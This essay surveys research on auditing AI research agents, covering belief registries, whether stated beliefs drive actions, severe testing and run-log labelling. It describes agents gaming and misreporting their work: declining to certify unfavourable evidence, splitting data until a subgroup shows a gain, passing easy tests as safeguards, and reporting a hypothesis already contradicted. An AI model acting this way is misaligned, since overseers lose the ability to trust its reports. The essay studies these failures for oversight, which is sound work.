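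In one of the logs, the agent proposed a hypothesis with a belief of 0.35, attached a piece of evidence, lowered its belief to 0.16 and declared the hypothesis refuted. By Bayes's rule, that drop implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.35, which is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The agent could reach a verdict on weak evidence because its belief started low. From 0.7, it would have needed a ratio of about 0.11 to reach 0.2. An assessor should therefore check how far the belief moved, and on what evidence, before relying on the word "refuted".

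The agent states these probabilities itself; the protocol does not calculate them. The agent also certifies its own evidence, so it could protect a favoured hypothesis by declining to certify results that go against it. Because the log keeps uncertified evidence, an assessor can check whether the agent declines to certify unfavourable results more often than favourable ones. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing self-certification with programmed checks or a separate auditing agent.

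The log omits any result that the agent does not attach to a hypothesis. In one run with GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but attached none of the results to a hypothesis. An assessor reading only the log would have seen three untested hypotheses.

### The comparison with a planning agent

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared their agent with one that makes a plan, carries it out and replans. Both agents used GPT-5.5, had the same computational tools and goal, and ran three times. The researchers sorted the steps of each run into hypotheses, tests, evidence, belief updates, judgements and changes to hypotheses, adapting a scheme from Ríos-García and colleagues. In the planning agent's runs, 83% of the steps were tests and 0% were belief updates. In the runs of their own agent, which used the protocol, a belief update came directly after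 evidence 78% of the time.

But the protocol itself requires the belief updates that the researchers counted. To attach evidence, the agent has to state a probability in the same tool call. The researchers counted that call as evidence, and also as a belief update if the probability changed. The planning agent had no such tool, so its updates counted only if GPT-5.5 identified them when classifying its free text.

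The 0% means that the planning agent did not write out belief updates unprompted, which makes it harder to audit. It may still have changed its mind in response to results. The comparison did not measure which agent reached more accurate conclusions, so it cannot establish that writing down beliefs improved the research.

### Why no favoured hypothesis failed

With the protocol, the agent revised its beliefs both up and down. On one task, it gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and then lowered it to 0.14. It proposed a refined version at 0.58 and lowered that to 0.18. But across all three tasks, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported.

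Takahara and Mizoguchi give two possible explanations. The agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested its favoured hypotheses severely enough to overturn them. The first has some support, because the agent checked the final rule for each task by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined. But if the agent's probabilities were calibrated, about one in five hypotheses rated at 0.8 should have failed. Ten independent hypotheses at 0.8 would all hold only 11% of the time, and twenty only 1%. These hypotheses were related, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Still, if the hypotheses an agent rates at 0.8 always succeed, either its probabilities are too low or its tests are not strict enough.

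The threshold for "supported" does little to show whether the agent has good judgement or its tests are too easy. Hypotheses that the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the required 0.8. The earlier hypotheses had evidence behind them, but a merged hypothesis starting at that level could meet the threshold without any new support. To tell good judgement from easy tests, an assessor needs to know how probable an unfavourable result was if the hypothesis was false. In the entry for the attention change, that probability is 0.98. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol has the agent record a predicted observation but not this probability.

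### Three other ways to keep the record

Other systems record more than one belief, and their developers did measure whether results improved. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent maintains several competing causal models. Each model specifies which variables affect which others and gives an equation for each effect. Before an experiment is run, every model predicts the outcome, and the agent picks the experiment on which the predictions differ most. A revised model is kept only if it also accounts for the results of earlier experiments.

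Zhao and colleagues tested an agent that keeps several causal models and uses their predictions to choose experiments that could separate them. The tests used 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. With GPT-5.5, this agent scored 75% on explaining the law, compared with 52% for an ordinary agent, and needed fewer experiments. It scored 63% when limited to one causal model, and 47% when it kept several models but its experiments were chosen at random. Predictions apparently helped only when the agent used them to choose a test that could separate the models. However, the researchers did not test the agent with only the advance predictions removed.

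*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the criteria for support and falsification before each experiment, along with the predictions of rival hypotheses. Each hypothesis has the form "under this condition, this action will produce this result." Ordinary code then classifies the outcome as support, a counterexample or inconclusive. If the required condition never held, for example, the test counts neither for nor against the hypothesis. The surprising result that first suggested a hypothesis is never enough to establish it.

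In a simulated laboratory, the agent had to discover a law linking a crystal's properties to a reactor's resonance, then use it to tune the reactor. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 easier tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three other agents completed none. EvoBelief also had code that fitted laws to the measurements, so its advantage cannot be attributed to the recorded predictions alone. In a more direct test of revision, a grid game changed which key opened a door, without warning, halfway through a series of episodes. EvoBelief dropped its old rule after the counterexamples, ran new experiments and learned the replacement. On layouts reserved for testing, it solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for a matched agent that could not use learned rules.

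*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, a system that keeps a tree of hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it records a belief and whether each experiment supports the hypothesis, conflicts with it or has no bearing on it. It also records gaps that might suggest new hypotheses. On a benchmark of altered physical laws, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but failed to revise its hypothesis fell from 15.7% to 9.5% of 243 runs, and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. Removing only the belief updates lowered accuracy to 57.7%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the system. The updates mattered more on a set of enzyme problems, where removing them lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 67.9%.

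EpiCompass records relative beliefs, which always add up to 1 across the hypotheses on the tree, so an assessor can't read them the same way as the 0.6 for the attention change. They add up to 1 even if every hypothesis on the tree is wrong, and adding a rival hypothesis can lower the belief in an existing one without any new evidence against it.

### Whether a recorded belief is only for show

A recorded belief is text that a language model produced on request. The agent may write 0.13 because the form has a space for a number, then choose its next experiment on other grounds. If so, the assessor would learn little from even a perfect registry about why the agent acted as it did.

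Researchers have studied a similar problem in written reasoning since at least 2023. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added features to prompts that biased models' answers, and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short or corrupted models' reasoning to see whether the answers changed. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applied Lanham's approach to an agent based on GPT-4o. It inverted the first step of the agent's reasoning, let the agent continue, and used another model to compare the new answer with the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases.

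These figures are weak evidence that the agent's stated reasoning did not determine its answers. Khanzadeh describes 500 questions but an audit of only 30 reasoning traces, too few to produce all three percentages. The agent also often noticed and corrected the planted error, as a careful reasoner would. In one case, the altered reasoning began by denying that humans cause climate change, and the agent still reached its original answer.

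Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this ambiguity by changing the model's internal activations instead of its text. The model had to follow a chain of made-up facts, writing down each step. As it wrote a step, the researchers substituted activations from a run in which that step had a different result. They then checked whether the final answer changed to the one implied by the different result. The answer changed this way for 76.9% of steps in a model with 4 billion parameters and 54.8% in one with 1.7 billion. In the smaller model, the rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems. Editing the text gave rates that were higher by about 10 points or more in both models.

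The difference between these results is probably due largely to the task. A model that already knows the answer can give it regardless of its reasoning, but it cannot recall the conclusion of a chain of invented facts. A research agent running a new experiment is closer to the second case, though it may rely on memory when testing a well-known method.

Written reasoning can also determine what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that had to decide whether to move files that might be locked. In one set of paired cases, an agent using its own reasoning moved the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked file in 37. When the researchers swapped in the reasoning written for the opposite case, the agent moved the locked file in 39 cases and the unlocked file in 4.

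A stated belief covers less than a full chain of reasoning and appears to be less closely linked to action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted gpt-oss-20b while it reasoned about moves in a grid world and forced it to choose one. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, and changes in its reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in that preference. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still moved that way. The scaffold should ask for a belief before the agent begins planning its next step, to reduce the risk that the belief merely justifies a choice already made.

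The link between stated beliefs and decisions is closer in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas, including forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they asked for probabilities and decisions in 16 different ways, including which experimental condition to follow up. They then inferred a single underlying belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. It was much less informative for weak models. But these were all single decisions, so the result may not hold over a long research run.

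Smolin and Wilder also found that the belief depends on the reasoning that came before it. When two models each reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. An assessor should therefore record the belief of the agent doing the research, since a fresh copy of the same model may give a different probability.

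### Comparing beliefs with actions and spending

The assessor can check whether the recorded belief predicts the agent's next action and how much of its computing budget it uses on each hypothesis. Suppose the agent lowers its belief in the attention change to 0.13. If it then briefly inspects the code and moves on, its actions fit the entry. If it uses most of its remaining budget to tune the same change, the entry probably had little influence on its decision.

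The assessor should separate spending on tests of a hypothesis from spending on work that assumes it, such as training a larger model with the new attention built in. Other things being equal, spending on tests should be highest for middling beliefs, because an agent at 0.5 could learn a lot from another test, while one at 0.98 has little reason to run it. Spending on further work should rise with belief. A code check that uses little of the budget may be worthwhile even at 0.13. Verdicts are a less useful check on the recorded beliefs, because the registry in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol forces the two to agree.

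Even if an agent's recorded beliefs match its actions well, the beliefs may not influence the actions. The agent might write a low number and move on after every bad score simply because the score was bad. The assessor should check whether the recorded belief predicts the next action better than the latest score alone does. A stronger test would be to copy the run, change the recorded 0.13 to 0.6, and see whether the agent's next step changes.

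Actions can also reveal information that a recorded belief leaves out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tested for this by asking models for a probability and a medical diagnosis in separate conversations. Adding the diagnosis to the probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, although the averages for individual models were imprecise. The diagnosis would not have helped if the probability had captured everything the model knew about the condition. A research agent would show the equivalent warning sign if its spending predicted which hypotheses turn out true even after the assessor accounted for its recorded beliefs.

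An agent could pass these tests and still misreport deliberately, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* acknowledges. A sufficiently capable agent could keep its false reports consistent with its actions. But for ordinary research agents, the more basic check still seems to be missing, since none of these studies compares recorded beliefs with spending over a whole research run. Takahara and Mizoguchi's registry already stores the beliefs, and the run log contains the tool calls needed to work out the spending.

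## Checking that the agent ran tests that could prove it wrong

An agent can revise a hypothesis in response to a disconfirming result only if it gets one. If an agent runs only tests it is bound to pass, an assessor cannot score how often it revises after such results. An assessor who takes its clean record for good judgement will reward it for avoiding tests it might fail. The favoured hypotheses of Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent all ended as supported, which may be because it judged well or because its tests were too easy to pass. The assessor should therefore examine the tests before computing any revision score.

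### Wason's number task

In the classic study of this problem, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, or triples, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. His rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The table shows one student's whole session.

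| Triples she tried | Her reasons | Did they fit? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | Two added each time; even numbers in order | Yes, all four | Add two each time (wrong) |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | The middle number is the mean of the other two | Yes, both | The middle number is the mean (wrong) |
| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | The same number added each time | Yes, both | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount (wrong) |
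| 12 8 4 | The same number subtracted each time | No | Add the same number each time (wrong) |
| 1 4 9 | Any three numbers in order | Yes | Any three numbers in order (right) |

Wason's participant first announced her rule, that the numbers go up in twos, after four successful tests. Wason's rule was only that the numbers go up, so every triple that fitted her rule also fitted his, and testing more of them could not have revealed her mistake. She needed a triple that broke her rule but fitted his, such as 1 4 9, which she eventually tried.

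Her second, third and fourth rules are also nearly the same rule in different words. Wason noticed three students doing this, and thought that rewording the rule made them believe they had changed it. An assessor should check the run log for the same thing, because a reworded hypothesis can be mistaken for a revised one.

Wason counted how often each student's triples conflicted with the reasons the student had given, and divided by how often they agreed. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first was wrong. The successful students also tried more triples before announcing anything, an average of 8 compared with 3.7, so patience may account for part of the difference.

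### When an expected success can still refute

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed that whether a tester should look for cases that the hypothesis predicts will fail depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. For example, suppose the guess is "goes up in twos" and there are three possible true rules.

| True rule | The guess is | Can a triple that fits the guess refute it? | Can a triple that breaks the guess refute it? |
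|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes: 2 4 7 fits the true rule |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Yes: 1 3 5 does not fit | Yes: 4 6 2 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes: 1 3 5 does not fit | No |

Wason designed his task so that people's guesses would be too narrow. In the third row, someone who tried only triples that didn't fit the guess would be the one to go wrong.

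A tester doesn't usually know which row applies, but can estimate which kind of test is likelier to refute. Let t be the share of all cases that have the property of interest and h the share that the hypothesis predicts will have it. Write z⁺ for the chance that a predicted success turns out a failure, and z⁻ for the chance that a predicted failure turns out a success. Then

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ × (1 − h)/h.

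If the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases, h equals t and this reduces to z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t)/t. When one case in ten has the property, a test of a predicted success is then nine times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a test of a predicted failure. This simplification doesn't hold in Wason's task, because "goes up in twos" covers far fewer triples than "increasing", so h is much smaller than t.

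Changes that improve a language model are rare. Karpathy's agent found 20 in 700 experiments. So when an agent trains a model with a change it expects to help, the result may well prove it wrong, and the assessor should not mark the agent down for testing changes it expects to work.

### Language models on the number task

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a larger version of Wason's task. They built sets of four rules that a single triple could satisfy. One set was "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3", and the triple −9, 55, −71 fits all four. The model was given such a triple and had to find which rule was the hidden one. In each of 45 rounds, it guessed the rule, proposed a triple and was told whether that triple fit the hidden rule. There were 80 games, covering four sets, five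 triples per set and each of the four rules as the hidden one. Another model translated each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fit the guess.

The study covered eight models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, and three sizes of Qwen3. The Qwen3 models played with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 11 settings. With ordinary instructions, the models solved from 6% of games (the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning) to 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was below 1 in every setting. It was lowest, at 0.14, for the largest Qwen3 with reasoning, which tried about seven triples that agreed with its guess for each one that conflicted.

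Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick one feature of the previous triple and build a new triple that is opposite in that respect. In Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules, one for triples called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for triples called MED, which do not. To look for MED triples, it has to try triples that break the DAX rule. The table averages the results over settings.

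| | Solved: ordinary | Solved: Think-in-Opposites | Solved: Dual-Goal | Ratio: ordinary | Ratio: Think-in-Opposites | Ratio: Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six settings with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Five settings without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The study's main gain, from 42% to 56%, is the average of the two remedies for models that reason. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped slightly and Dual-Goal made results worse.

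Within each row, settings with higher ratios tended to solve more games. Between rows the relation reversed, and the models without reasoning had the higher ratio but solved fewer than half as many games as those with reasoning. Switching on reasoning in the largest Qwen3 raised its success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The ratio is therefore not a sound basis for ranking different kinds of model.

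Raising a model's ratio doesn't always improve its success either. In a shorter version of the game, the researchers listed 12 candidate rules and told the model that all were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites then raised the middle-sized Qwen3's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. The ratio is also open to Klayman and Ha's objection. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their rules are generally broad, but the test set includes "all cube numbers". If a model's guess is broader than that rule, a triple that fits the guess can refute it, yet the test still counts as confirmatory in the ratio.

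The researchers also trained models to test this way without the special instructions. They fine-tuned models, using the ordinary prompt, on the triples and reasoning that a model had produced under Think-in-Opposites. The largest Qwen3, trained on its own output, rose from 41% to 64%. The smallest rose from 21% to 59% when trained on the largest model's output. It reached 44% when its teacher had used ordinary instructions, so having a stronger teacher accounted for much of the gain.

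Some of the training carried over to other tasks. In the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists devised for children, the player places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on and by what rule. After training on number triples alone, the largest Qwen3 model improved from 57% to 77% on this test, but the smallest barely improved. On competition mathematics problems, with up to five retries after a wrong answer, the smallest model improved from 33% to 60%, while the largest model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

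All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may test their guesses better. The score is also an incomplete measure of revision, because a game counts as solved if any of the 45 guesses was right, even if the model then abandoned the correct rule.

### How probable was a failing result?

The ratio does not carry over well to machine-learning experiments. An agent that thinks its attention change helps will nearly always train a model with the change and look for a gain. Whether that is a serious test depends on the details, so for each test in the log, the assessor should ask how likely a failing result was if the hypothesis was false.

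The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably find a hypothesis false when the hypothesis is false. *Severe Testing* (2019) says a conjecture has not passed a severe test if researchers kept it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) adds that the test should probably find the hypothesis false "just if it is". This excludes tests that a hypothesis would fail even if it were true, as when a bug prevents a change to a model's attention mechanism from having any effect.

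The table compares two tests the agent might run. The first is the one in its registry entry. In the second, it scores both copies on 50 questions and treats the hypothesis as safe unless the new copy does significantly worse. As before, there is a 10% chance of a bug and the agent starts at 0.6.

| | Severe test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20,000 | 50 |
| Standard error | 0.5 points | 10 points |
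| Failing result | A gain below 1 point | A drop of more than 20 points |
| Chance of failing if the change adds nothing | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Chance of failing if the change adds 2 points | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Belief after a pass | 0.98 | 0.60 |

A useless change has about a 79% chance of passing ten easy tests in a row, each on fresh questions, but it would pass the severe test only once in 44 tries. The agent can still truthfully report a pass on the easy test as "no significant loss of accuracy", which sounds like a safeguard.

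An agent can also turn a severe test into an easy one after it has the data. Suppose it finds no overall gain, splits the 20,000 questions into 16 types of document, and announces success if any type shows a gain of at least 2 points. Each type has 1,250 questions and a standard error of 2 points. If the change does nothing, each type has a 16% chance of showing such a gain, and the chance that at least one does is 94%. The agent's report may mention only the type that improved, so the assessor has to count the comparisons in the action record.

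A test's severity also depends on which alternative to the hypothesis is true. If the real gain is 1 point rather than 0, the large test produces a failing result only about 55% of the time, so it is a poor test of whether the gain is 2 points or 1, even though it is a severe test of whether the gain is 2 points or 0. The assessor should specify the alternative before estimating the probability of a failing result.

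These figures can be rough. An assessor can sort tests into those that would probably have failed if the hypothesis were false, those that might have and those that almost certainly would not. If the agent ran only tests of the last kind on a hypothesis, the assessor should record it as untested and leave it out of the revision score.

### Requiring attempts at refutation

Some researchers want to make such tests a condition of accepting what agents find. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a falsification-first standard for claims that rest on agents' analyses of existing data. Each claim should come with the best attempt to refute it, including checks for confounding, biased selection, measurement error and arbitrary choices in the analysis. Journals would require a package that reruns the analysis, and reviewers could use their own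 agents to try to refute the main claim. Scientists have long known that they should try to refute their own claims, but they preferred to spend the time on new papers. An agent that can produce an analysis quickly and with little effort can attempt to refute it just as easily.

Fa and Culjak showed the danger by giving two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices in their analysis, and each found what it was told to find. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.0045 points for each extra unit of vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0068 to −0.0023. The second reported a rise of 0.0005, with an interval from −0.0050 to 0.0060.

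Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions, but the second interval contains the first agent's estimate. With an interval that wide, the second analysis would have detected an effect of that size only about a third of the time. The second agent found nothing partly because its test was weak. The proposal has the same problem, because an agent told to break a claim can "refute" a true claim with an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect. Attempts at refutation need the same check for severity as the original tests.

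Fa and Culjak also argue that further analysis of one dataset cannot answer questions that require a new experiment, and that an agent's findings should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. An agent that trains models is better placed than one limited to data from a health survey, because it can make new measurements whenever its budget allows.

### POPPER and e-values

Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that their standard is feasible. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute hypotheses because they can never prove them. For example, given the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, POPPER tries to reject the null hypothesis that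 ZAP70 does not regulate it.

One agent sees the column names of the available data, but not their contents, and proposes a measurable consequence of the main hypothesis and a test for it. A model discards the test if it judges it irrelevant to that hypothesis. Otherwise, a second agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. These steps repeat until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.

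Repeated testing creates a problem. An agent that runs five independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.1 has a 41% chance of a false positive. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value, p, into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In the worked example the conversion is

e = 0.5 / √p.

An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bet makes no money on average, even if the winnings are reinvested in further bets. POPPER therefore multiplies the e-values. Such bets can turn one dollar into ten or more at most 10% of the time, so if POPPER validates a hypothesis only when the product reaches 10, it validates at most 10% of false hypotheses. For an error rate of α, the threshold is 1/α. The guarantee holds no matter when the agent stops testing, provided that each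 p-value is valid given what came before.

For ZAP70, the first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, so its e-value was 0.5. The second found that the gene's activity correlated with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. Its p-value of 0.0088 gives an e-value of 5.3, which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third test didn't finish and produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, had a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, which implies that the third test also counted as 0.5. POPPER validated the hypothesis because the final product was well above the threshold of 10.

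Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys any true relationship. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, POPPER validated 8% to 10% of false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of true ones on three benchmarks. Combining the p-values with an older standard method produced a false positive rate of 17% to 31%. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER on one benchmark but took almost ten times as long.

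The guarantee depends on the model's judgement as well as on the mathematics. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, false positives reached 78% on one benchmark. Each test must also be one that should find nothing if the null hypothesis is true. The correlation across tissues may not meet this requirement, because two genes can both be active in immune cells without either regulating the other. The error rates were measured on shuffled data, which contain no such correlations, so they probably understate this risk. Fa and Culjak point to a case in which POPPER treated a genetic association in one type of immune cell as evidence of regulation that did not exist.

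Even with a 10% false-positive rate, most validated hypotheses can be false. If an agent proposes 100 hypotheses of which 10 are true, and POPPER validates 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, it will validate 6 true hypotheses and 9 false ones. Huang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every submitted hypothesis is false, so every validated one is false too.

### What POPPER leaves open about the agent's beliefs

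POPPER tries to falsify the null hypothesis, not the agent's hypothesis, and it has no verdict of "refuted". If the product of the e-values never reaches 10, the agent's hypothesis is "unvalidated", which may mean that it is false or only that the tests were weak. To give an agent a result that calls for revision, an assessor could make "the change adds at least 2 points" the null hypothesis. A measured gain of 0 with a standard error of 0.5 points would then have an e-value of about 89, enough to reject that claim. With a standard error of 2 points, the e-value would be 1.3, which is almost no evidence against it. Both figures assume that the code works.

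POPPER's verdict is calculated outside the model, so the agent that designed the tests need not accept it, lower its confidence or change its plans. An e-value is also not a degree of belief, because it ignores how plausible the hypothesis was before the tests. An agent can run a severe test and compute the result correctly, but still draw the wrong conclusion. In 128 failed POPPER runs, the most common error, found in 36%, was misinterpreting what a p-value meant in context.

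## Labelling the run log

An agent can test its hypothesis, get a result that contradicts it, and ignore that result. To measure how often this happens, an assessor needs a way to count such cases in run logs. Ríos-García and colleagues developed one. They label each step of a log by its role in the inquiry, link the steps that bear on one another, and search the resulting graph for patterns, such as a hypothesis that the agent never changed after a result contradicted it.

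### Labels and links

The scheme has six labels. A hypothesis is a revisable claim about the system under study. A test is any action taken to get new information. Only tool results and the task description can count as evidence, so an agent can't create evidence by asserting something. A judgement is an interpretation that goes beyond repeating the evidence. An update is a change of hypothesis. A commitment is a conclusion that the agent has settled on without enough support and will not revise.

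The researchers' instructions to their labelling model differ slightly from this list. They treat an update as a link from an old hypothesis to a new one, and add labels for routine operations, such as copying a file, and for the final answer. The viewer for labelled logs in Corral, the group's software, still lists "update" as a kind of step. Anyone reusing the scheme should follow the instructions, because the definitions of the patterns depend on the link.

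There are five other links. "Tests" runs from a hypothesis or judgement to the test it prompts, and "observes" runs from a test to its result. "Informs" runs from evidence or a judgement to whatever the agent bases on it. "Contradicts" runs from evidence or a judgement to the hypothesis it counts against. "Competes with" joins two hypotheses the agent is weighing at the same time.

The table labels an invented log of the attention experiment by hand.

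| Step | What the log contains | Label | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent expects the new attention to add 2 points on long documents | Hypothesis 1 | |
| 2 | It trains a copy with the change and one without, and scores both on 20,000 questions | Test 1 | Hypothesis 1 *tests* |
| 3 | Both copies score 51.3% | Evidence 1 | Test 1 *observes* |
| 4 | The agent notes that the 2-point gain is missing | Judgement 1 | Evidence 1 *informs* it; it *contradicts* hypothesis 1 |
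| 5 | It suggests that the change helps only above 50,000 words | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 1 *updates to* it |
| 6 | It scores both copies on 20,000 questions about such documents | Test 2 | Hypothesis 2 *tests* |
| 7 | Both copies score 47.0% | Evidence 2 | Test 2 *observes* |
| 8 | The agent notes that there is no gain here either | Judgement 2 | Evidence 2 *informs* it; it *contradicts* hypothesis 2 |
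| 9 | It compares the internal outputs of the two copies | Test 3 | Judgement 2 *tests* |
| 10 | The outputs are identical on every document | Evidence 3 | Test 3 *observes* |
| 11 | The agent reports that the change helps on very long documents | Final answer, commitment | None |

The agent revised its hypothesis once, at step 5. At step 8 it found a second contradiction but still reported the contradicted hypothesis. Step 10 matters most because its identical outputs mean the change never took effect and both comparisons were worthless. The agent doesn't use this finding anywhere later in the log.

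Step 5 counts as a revision even though the test behind it was broken, because we label any change that a result caused in the agent's hypothesis as a revision, regardless of the change's size or whether it was justified.

### Six patterns in the graph

Ríos-García and colleagues define each pattern as an arrangement of labels and links, so a program can search for it. Six of their patterns are relevant to hypothesis revision.

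| Pattern | Definition | In the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation-driven revision | Evidence leads the agent to replace a hypothesis with a new one | Steps 3 to 5 |
| Contradiction without repair | A contradicted hypothesis gets neither an update nor an alternative | Hypothesis 2, from step 8 |
| Fixed belief trace | The agent revises no hypothesis anywhere in the log | Absent, because of step 5 |
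| Stalled revision | The agent revises a hypothesis and never tests the new version | Would appear if the log ended at step 5 |
| Evidence non-uptake | The agent collects a result and never uses it | Step 10 |
| Fixed hypothesis with test tuning | The agent keeps the hypothesis and repeatedly adjusts the test | Would appear if the agent kept hypothesis 1 and tried other question sets |

The written definition of refutation-driven revision mentions evidence but not contradiction. An assessor reusing it should also require a "contradicts" link. Otherwise, an agent that refines an idea after an encouraging result could count as having responded to a refutation.

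The researchers illustrate contradiction without repair with a task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester because simulations can be wrong. In another log from the same kind of task, a tool returned 20 candidate structures, including the correct one. The agent kept guessing structures one at a time and never used the list to narrow its guesses.

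The other patterns are less clearly failures. An agent whose first hypothesis was right would also leave a fixed belief trace. Stalled revision may be an ad hoc rescue, or the agent may have run out of budget before it could test the revised hypothesis. The study's table of definitions lists test tuning as a productive habit, but the accompanying text calls it a breakdown. It can be either, so the assessor has to look at why the agent changed the test. If the agent in the invented log had found the bug at step 10, fixed it and repeated the test, it would have been right to keep its hypothesis. If it had kept trying new sets of questions until one showed a gain, it would have been persisting.

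### What the labelled logs contained

The logs came from eight domains. Four mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure: simulating materials, building models of surfaces, training a machine-learning model to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to find something hidden, namely the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of a resistor network. Planning the synthesis of a molecule falls between the two groups.

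The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on these tasks more than 25,000 times in total, using two simple scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning along with its tool calls, while in the other it can call tools without explaining itself. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, to label 626 logs, all from ReAct because the method needs written reasoning. Experts who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels.

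In 68% of the labelled logs, the agent left at least one result unused. In 71% it never revised a hypothesis, and in 26% it revised one after a refutation. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in only 7% did it run several independent tests of the same hypothesis. The table gives the share of each model's logs that contained each pattern at least once, averaged over the environments.

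| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation-driven revision | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction without repair | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Fixed belief trace | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Stalled revision | 19% | 8% | 10% |
| Evidence non-uptake | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Fixed hypothesis with test tuning | 13% | 17% | 4% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |

An introductory passage in the study's appendix gives much lower rates of refutation-driven revision, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o. These figures conflict with the detailed table and with the 26% in the main text, and are presumably left over from an earlier round of labelling.

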